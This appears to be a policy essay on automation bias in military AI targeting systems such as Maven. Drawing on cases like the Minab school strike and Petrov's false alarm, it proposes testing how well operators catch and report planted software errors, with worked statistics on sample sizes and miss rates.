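Suppose Maven processes 13,000 targets, about the number that US forces struck in the first month, and 1% of the records (130) are outdated. Without flags, analysts catch 40% of these and 78 get through. The new software flags 80% of the outdated records (104) and 5% of the sound ones (about 644). Analysts who investigate every flag will let through at most 26 outdated records, even if they stop checking unflagged targets. But only one flag in seven is correct. If analysts tire of false alarms and dismiss half of the correct flags, and they also stop checking unflagged targets, 78 outdated records will get through, the same number as without flags, despite the extra work.

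Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who sees a flag and removes a school from today's target list has prevented one strike, but another command using the same database may select the school again next month unless someone corrects the record.

### Petrov's false alarm

The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recognised a problem and wrote it down, but the note did not reach anyone who corrected the target database. Under a strict definition of the reporting rate, it therefore doesn't count as a report. A tester who checked only whether the analyst had filed a note would have recorded a success. Testers should follow a report until somebody corrects the fault or decides not to.

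Noticing an error and telling the right person about it are separate acts, as the best-known false alarm of the Cold War shows. On 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system indicated to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty, that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He doubted that a real attack would begin with so few, and he knew that the system was new, so he decided that the alarm was probably false.

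Keating writes that Petrov judged the alarm to be false and chose not to alert his superiors. Petrov himself told the BBC in 2013 that he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Either choice might have avoided a retaliatory launch that night, but if he had kept quiet, the next officer on duty could have faced the same fault without knowing about it.

Reporting a malfunction also exposed Petrov to more risk than privately doubting the alarm did. He was not certain that he was right, and if the missiles had been real, he would have told headquarters to ignore an attack. He later said he was reprimanded for failing to keep his log properly during the incident. An officer who saw that happen might reasonably decide to report less in a future incident.

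### Making it safe to report

Civil aviation has dealt with this problem better than most fields. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

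The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, gives pilots, controllers, mechanics and others a way to pass on such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA cannot punish pilots, so they have less reason to fear reporting to it. Its staff read each report, remove details that could identify the sender, and publish alerts and a searchable database. The system has received more than two million reports.

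People who report also receive limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a pilot's lack of competence, and pilots lose it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years. Without these limits, people could escape punishment for recklessness by reporting it.

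A military version would be harder to run than NASA's. The false ship report drew on classified intercepts, so the independent body would need security clearances and its public alerts would have to omit much of the evidence. Immunity would also be more controversial. An analyst who honestly misread a chatbot's answer has a strong claim to immunity, but one who knowingly skipped a required check does not, even though the military would learn from that analyst's report too.

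A successful reporting system will make an organisation look worse if its leaders treat the number of reports as the number of mistakes. In Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital nursing units, the units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly had higher rates of detected errors. She had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. A researcher who observed the units without knowing their results found that nurses tended to discuss mistakes openly where rates were high and were more afraid of blame where rates were low.

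Edmondson argued that better-led teams were more willing to reveal their errors, not that they made more. This is persuasive, especially given the independent observations, but eight units is a small sample. She also could not know how many errors each unit had made. Some of the well-led units may have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would have created more opportunities for error.

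### Two units and twenty planted errors

The difficulty with counting reports is that the total depends on both noticing and telling:

reports per actual error = detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the share of errors that people notice. Suppose testers plant 20 errors in the software of each of two units.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 20 | 20 |
| Errors detected | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
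| Detected errors reported | 4 (25%) | 6 (75%) |
| Reports per actual error | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Units A and B had the same number of errors. B noticed fewer of them than A but reported a larger share of those it noticed, so A reported four errors and B reported six. A commander who sees only these reports may conclude that B is the worse unit or has the worse software.

The units need different remedies. A's operators notice most errors but keep quiet about them, so training them to be more sceptical would achieve little. They may need protection from blame, or a form that takes two minutes instead of 40. B's operators need better evidence on their screens, more time or more skill. A would send 12 reports if it reported the errors it detected at B's rate, and so would B if it detected errors at A's rate and kept its own reporting rate.

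A commander could reasonably prefer either unit. A misses four errors and B misses 12, so A is safer if each error could lead to a wrong strike. But if the same fault recurs across the force, B is likely to report it sooner to the people who can correct it. Each time the fault appears, A has a 20% chance of reporting it and B has a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one report after five appearances is 67% for A and 83% for B.

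Without planted errors, neither the commander nor the testers could work any of this out, because they wouldn't know how many errors there were. Six reports could come from 20 errors in a unit like B, or from ten errors in a unit that notices 80% of them and reports 75% of those it notices, which would make it better than both A and B. For the same reason, NASA's two million reports can't be used to calculate how often pilots make a particular mistake.

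Testers who plant errors know how many there were, but not how many operators noticed and didn't report. An operator who rejects a false label and says nothing looks the same in the reporting system as one who never saw the problem. Testers can find some of these unreported errors from overrides and changed decisions, and others by asking operators privately after the exercise. They should also count reports about correct outputs, because otherwise a unit that reports everything would get a perfect score while overwhelming the people who have to investigate.

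### What military personnel can report now

US personnel have several general channels for reporting problems. They can file a deficiency report about faulty equipment, and must do so within 24 hours of discovering a defect that could kill someone. Military rules also require them to report possible violations of the law of war. They can take other concerns to an inspector general, and the law protects them from reprisals for doing so. The British armed forces have a system for reporting air safety occurrences, with a confidential option.

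Most of these channels are better suited to reporting a broken part, a dangerous flight or misconduct than a wrong answer from software. A chatbot that misidentifies a cargo may be working as its makers intended, and if officials stop the operation in time, there is no accident or violation to report. Schuler cites CNN's finding that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. An analyst who catches a chatbot's mistake may therefore not know whether to tell a supervisor, the software's maker or the office that bought it.

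The US and its allies do not appear to publish figures on how often their personnel report faults in military AI. Many people could report them, as *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) shows for one system alone. If 100,000 users each noticed one fault a year and a quarter of those faults were reported, the military would have to handle 25,000 reports a year, or nearly 70 a day. Employing enough people to read them would be harder than adding a "report" button.

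Outsiders have learned the suspected causes of the ship incident and the Minab strike mainly from unnamed people who talked to journalists. One source told CNN, as quoted by The New Arab, that officials "knew within days" how the Minab mistake had happened. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that its forces had struck the site of the school. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week. But according to three sources, leaders then went months without ordering the third stage, a review of the intelligence behind the strike.

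No rule seems to have forced them to hurry. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, argues that after grave civilian harm the Pentagon should have to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Pausing after every serious incident would disrupt a war in which, according to the commentary, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. Reviewing the target data would be much less disruptive, and could reveal whether other schools are still listed as military sites.

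Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm, and so they don't get them.

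## What the cases share, and a test of operators built from them

These cases appear to conflict on how far people defer to machines. Holbrook's participants reversed most of the answers that a robot disputed. The Australian cadets mostly ignored wrong labels, and the Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI. The table compares the conditions under which they decided.

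| Case | Who | Could they know the right answer? | Was contrary evidence in view? | Time pressure | Feedback | Measure and main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | US Army crews | Not reliably | Very little | Seconds to about a minute | Only after firing | Outcomes: 2 of 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft |
| Skitka's cockpit | 80 students | Yes | Yes, on the same screen | Ten seconds per gauge event | Unclear | Wrong instructions followed: 65% |
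| Daly's fighter control | 40 Air Force students and cadets | Unclear | Only a general warning | Light or heavy load | Unclear | Advice accepted after a warning: 42% under light load, 62% under heavy |
| McGuirl and Sarter's icing flights | 30 instructor pilots | Partly | Yes, in how the aircraft responded | High | Immediate | Stalls: fewer with updated confidence |
| Holbrook's drone | 135 students, 423 adults | Only from memory | No | None when answering | None | Answers reversed after a disagreement: 58% and 67% |
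| Australian gunners | 81 cadets | Yes, less easily when blurred | Yes | Clips of about 20 seconds | Unclear | Right decisions despite wrong labels: 76% clear, 72% blurred |
| West Point aircraft | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | Yes at first, perhaps not after the advice | 7 or 10 seconds | In practice only | Wrong AI advice followed: 3.9% and 9.0% of trials |
| Israeli replica | 2,015 serving personnel | Unclear | More detail in one experiment | Unclear | Unclear | Willingness to approve strikes: lower for AI intelligence |
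| Casner's pilots | 16 airline pilots | Yes | Yes, on other instruments | Set by the flight | From the aircraft | Faults noticed: 47 of 48, many then mishandled |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | An analyst and officers | By checking the sources | In the underlying intelligence | Aircraft already in the air | Before boarding | No measure; officials stopped the operation |
| Minab, 2026 | US targeting staff | Unclear | Perhaps not | First day of a war | After the strike | No measure; missiles hit a school |

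### Why the results differ

Holbrook's participants deferred when they had nothing left to check, so a tester can learn little about vigilance from their reversals. But operators can also miss errors when the evidence is on the screen. Skitka's students could see the correct gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions, while wrong labels had almost no effect on the Australian cadets. The most likely reason is that checking took the students more effort. They had to look away from a tracking task to read a gauge, whereas the cadets were already watching the labelled object.

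The counting rules also differ enough that the same operator's behavior can produce three different results. Suppose an operator judges 100 cases and initially gets 70 right. An adviser that is right half the time disputes 35 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. The operator reverses 40% of the disputed answers and never changes an undisputed one.

| What the researcher counts | Result |
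|---|---|
| Reversals after a disagreement, as in Holbrook's study | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Switches to wrong advice among all trials, apparently the West Point count of automation bias | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| Trials with right advice and no switch, apparently the West Point count of algorithm aversion | 44 of 100 (44%) |

If the same operator reversed half of the answers that a human adviser disputed, comparing the two sources would also show aversion to AI. The Israeli result measures this kind of preference between sources, not missed errors.

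A fairer comparison uses the share of correct first answers that people abandoned after wrong advice. The rough estimates derived earlier put that share at 53% for Holbrook's students, 35% for the civilians in the West Point study and 10% for the cadets. The students' share is about five times the cadets' on this measure, compared with 15 times in the published figures of 58% and 3.9%.

Some of the remaining difference may be due to who the participants were, but the West Point cadets were also much better at the task than the civilians. General reasoning about soldiers can support either result. Before seeing their data, Kahn and colleagues argued that officers might defer more than civilians because they need to act fast and know their own limits, or less because they train with military technology and expect to use it in combat.

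The evidence that tasks matter is stronger. In Daly's experiment, a heavier workload alone made similar people accept doubtful advice more often. In their 2024 report on AI safety, Kahn and colleagues group the causes of automation bias under the user, the technical design and the organisation. They acknowledge that time limits, difficulty, workload and stress can strengthen or weaken the bias, but leave these outside their study. A test of operators must include them, because a unit that passes in calm conditions may fail in combat.

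### What official rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They want the Pentagon to make a named person accountable for each engagement that uses such software, and to have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. That would close a gap in the policy, but requiring operators to review targets carefully doesn't show that they catch mistakes.

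CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also argues that the directive should cover targeting software. Its proposed definition applies to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, that definition would still exclude a system that recommends a strike and waits for approval.

The policy has been changing in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo in January apparently removed the human-judgment requirement. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published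 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, so new wording may since have replaced the 2023 version.

The Pentagon's rules for operational testing, which examines how a system performs in realistic use, come closer to addressing automation bias. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies to AI-enabled systems generally, so it can cover decision-support software that the directive does not. It requires testers to evaluate the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour by the system. It also calls for test data that developers have never seen and that may include erroneous inputs, which is close to planting errors. But the manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it does not cover chatbots like the one behind the false ship report. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial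 Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

Congress has considered going further. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would require that operators "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors". Before the military fields a system, officials would have to verify that its displays and training had been shown to support appropriate human judgment. The bill covers AI capabilities as well as weapons, but it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a lawyer might argue that this includes decision-support software. Another exemption, for supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, would probably cover Patriot when it is used against missiles.

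*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee put much of this bill into its draft of the 2027 defence act. The draft adds a repository for failures and near misses, and a study of how AI use affects essential military skills. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* also contains an AI incident reporting programme. Liang describes the House bill as less specific, and the Senate provisions' path through Congress as uncertain. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational-test office by two-thirds. LawAI reports that the 2026 defence act already requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, but a model's good score doesn't show how well its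 operators catch its mistakes.

In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, which is meant to put the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice. Principles such as responsibility and understanding give testers a purpose, but they don't set the number of errors an operator must catch.

Two international texts mention automation bias by name. Kahn and colleagues quote the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration says states should train personnel to understand these systems well enough to make sound judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A provisional May 2025 text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias as far as possible.

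None of these American or international texts sets a pass mark for operators' detection of errors. The same pass mark for every system would be a poor rule. Operators who catch 90% of errors miss 2 errors per 1,000 outputs if the system is wrong 2% of the time, and 10 if it is wrong 10% of the time. But a military could require each programme to set its own pass mark before testing begins, based on the system's error rate and the harm a missed error would do. Without one, officials can decide that any result is good enough.

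### A test for a targeting cell

A targeting cell is a team that reviews possible targets and prepares strikes for a commander's approval. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a cell that had more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In the test proposed here, operators use a copy of their normal software with no connection to live weapons or databases. They begin with 40 scenes without recommendations. Over the next two days, they judge 400 outputs. Half are labels, of which 10 are wrong. The other half are scenes without an alert, of which 10 contain a target the software missed. These silent failures test for omission errors.

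Some of the scenes that operators judge unaided should be ones that other operators see with a deliberately wrong label from the software. If operators misjudge 12% of those scenes unaided and 20% with the wrong label, the label accounts for about eight percentage points of the error rate. Without the unaided baseline, a tester would attribute the full 20% to the software.

Each planted error needs contrary evidence that an operator can find in the time available. To check this, testers can give the scenes to experienced people outside the study, with the same screens and time limits but without the labels. They should drop any scene that these people usually get wrong. The evidence should also come from a source independent of the software, such as raw video or a dated property record.

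Testers then randomly assign operators to one of two displays. One shows the software's average accuracy, 95%, and the other shows a confidence figure for each label. The confidence figures must be accurate, so some wrong labels must have high confidence. For example, of 200 labels, 100 could show 98% and include two errors, while the other 100 show 92% and include eight. If every planted error had low confidence, operators could pass by obeying the figure without looking at the scene. Scenes without an alert have no figure on either display, so testers can use them to check whether confidence figures draw attention away from what the software has not marked.

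Every operator works under both a low and a high workload, with half of the planted errors in each. An output might arrive every minute under the low workload and every 30 seconds under the high one, when operators must also answer radio messages. Half of the operators should start with the high workload, so that practice and tiredness don't distort the comparison.

The screen has an override button and a separate button that reports the fault to the people who could correct it. Testers should first measure how long the override takes under the high workload, so that they don't mistake a slow control for deference to the AI.

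| Step | What testers record | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Windows opened, or eye movements | Share of errors for which the operator viewed the contrary evidence |
| Recognising | Answers during pauses after a random quarter of outputs | Share of errors for which the operator described the conflict |
| Deciding | The operator's final judgement on every output, right or wrong | Miss rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c |
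| Overriding | Button presses and their timing | Share of rejected outputs stopped before the deadline |
| Reporting | Messages, and who received them | Share of recognised errors that reached someone able to correct them; false reports per 100 right outputs |

The pauses must follow correct outputs as well as wrong ones, or operators will learn that a question means an error. Testers should also record how much the team talks. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which crews whose electronic checklist gave them wrong cues talked less before deciding than crews with paper checklists.

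Suppose 56 operators use each display, so that each group faces 560 wrong labels. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Average accuracy shown | Confidence shown for each label |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed the evidence | 504 | 532 |
| Recognised the conflict (estimated from the pauses) | 476 | 518 |
| Rejected the label | 459 | 510 |
| Overrode it in time | 448 (80%) | 504 (90%) |
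| Reported it | 112 | 126 |

The second display halves the misses, from 112 to 56. Half of that improvement comes from operators viewing evidence that the other group left unopened. The reporting rate is about 24% in both groups (112 of 476 and 126 of 518), so a unit that bought the better display would still need to make reporting easier or safer.

Each group sees 10,640 correct labels. If the display also raises needless overrides from 5% to 8%, the second group makes about 319 more of them while preventing 56 misses. The display is then worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as a needless override. Most of the reduction in misses comes from operators' greater readiness to object, since c falls from 0.40 to 0.06 while d′ rises only from 2.49 to 2.69.

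After six months, the same operators repeat the test with new scenes of equal difficulty. The unaided part shows whether they have lost skill, provided that a comparison group has worked without the software, and the aided part shows whether they have stopped checking. By contrast, the Coons and Reed bill would treat a system's verification as valid for three years. If a third of a cell's operators leave each year, about 30% of the operators originally tested will remain when the verification expires.

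A major software update is another reason to repeat the test. Kahn and colleagues describe a December 2023 recall in which Tesla added alerts to two million cars to keep drivers attentive, but gave the drivers no training. Four months later the US road-safety regulator began investigating the update. Testing drivers before and after the update would have shown whether the alerts worked.

### How many errors and operators

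To find out whether one display leads to fewer misses than another, testers need enough wrong outputs to rule out luck. The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of wrong outputs needed in each group and p̄ is the average of the two rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5% when the displays are equally good. The figure 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For miss rates of 20% and 10%, n is about 199.

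That would be enough if each operator saw only one wrong output. When each sees several, the results overlap, because a careful operator tends to catch most of them and a careless one tends to miss most of them. With m wrong outputs per operator and a correlation of ρ between one person's results, testers must multiply n by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each operator sees 10 wrong outputs and the correlation is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. Each group then needs about 557 wrong outputs, or 56 operators. The correlation is an assumption, so testers should estimate it in a small trial first.

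Showing each operator more errors reduces the number of operators needed, but only to a point. With 20 errors each, the test still needs 48 operators per group, and no number of errors would bring that below about 40. The workload comparison needs fewer operators because each one experiences both conditions. On the same assumptions, and if workload affects everyone about equally, 32 operators would be enough to detect the same difference.

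Two groups of 56 make 112 operators, or about six cells of 20. If one in five moves to another post within six months, testers need to start with 140, so several units would have to take part.

A single cell can use the test to find gross problems, but not to prove that it is safe. If a cell misses none of 60 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be nearly 5%, because a cell with that rate would catch all 60 about one time in 20. That bound assumes the 60 results are independent. If six operators saw 10 errors each, with the same correlation of 0.2, their results would provide about as much information as 21 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as roughly 13%.

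Testers should therefore compare the maximum allowed miss rate with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval rather than the observed rate. If a group misses 10% of 560 errors, the interval for its miss rate is about 6% to 14%, so the group would pass if the maximum were 15% but fail if it were 12%.

### Rare errors

In this test, one output in 20 is wrong. A system in service might be wrong only once in 1,000 outputs, and people who rarely encounter errors look for them less. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in 100 did. Later work by the same group found that people mostly became less ready to report a target rather than less able to see one.

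A frequent-error test could therefore considerably overstate how well a cell will catch errors in service. Suppose operators catch 90% of errors in the test and needlessly object to 8% of right outputs. If their sensitivity stays the same in service but their criterion for objecting rises by 0.6, they will catch only 75% of errors, and their miss rate will rise from 10% to 25%. Some of this change is reasonable, since an objection is more likely to be mistaken when errors are rare.

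Testers can measure the effect by giving some operators the same errors at a lower rate. Ten errors at a rate of one in 100 require 1,000 labels, which a cell could work through at 50 a day during four weeks of routine training. Comparing these operators with those in the two-day test would show how steeply misses rise as errors become rarer. At a rate of one in 10,000, however, 10 errors would require 100,000 labels, so testers can only extrapolate for very rare errors and should say so when they report a miss rate.

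They should also analyse each operator's first planted error separately, because at that point the operator has had no reason to become suspicious. With 112 operators, a 20% miss rate on first errors would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That margin is too wide to compare the displays but narrow enough to show whether the later results look much better than the first.

### Operators who know they are being watched

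Operators who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. They should still know that their unit takes part in such tests, even though secrecy would reduce this effect, and they would probably find out anyway. Testers can withhold when errors will appear and how many there will be. Mixing the test scenes into several weeks of ordinary training also makes it harder for operators to stay on guard.

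The remaining bias probably raises scores in most cases, so a poor score is stronger evidence than a good one. Operators who miss many errors while trying to impress an examiner are unlikely to do better when nobody is watching. Some operators could also do worse because they are nervous, and others could object to everything because they expect tricks, but the false-alarm rate would reveal those indiscriminate objections.

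Fatigue and danger are harder to reproduce. In his Modern War Institute article, Hay urges the Army to run experiments on reliance at its combat training centres, where units already work under stress. He suggests comparing sleep-deprived units with rested ones, and comparing confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes. A tired cell at a training centre should be a better guide to wartime performance than a rested one in a classroom, although nobody at the centre fears killing the wrong person.

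### Errors in live systems

The most realistic test would plant errors in the system that operators use in war. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener that the weapons were fictional. Missing a fictional weapon does no harm, and catching one takes a few seconds. But in a targeting system, a missed planted error could lead to a strike on a real building, and a caught one could distract the cell from a real threat. Operators might also dismiss a genuine warning as another test. Bainbridge had a similar concern, fearing that deliberate failures would destroy operators' trust.

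Testers should therefore keep planted errors out of live systems. Simulators carry some risk too if their data can leak. If someone copied a false record into an official target database, it could stay there for years, as the outdated entry for the Minab school did. Every planted record needs a permanent mark that makes live software reject it, and someone outside the test team should confirm afterwards that the record has been deleted.

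Commanders can study live decisions without planting errors. A second team could recheck a random sample of accepted recommendations against the original evidence, without seeing the software's label. If 1% of accepted recommendations are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three errors. That is too few to compare displays or operators, but a sample of this size could show whether the true rate is closer to 10%. The unit could also correct the record of each error found before another cell relied on it.
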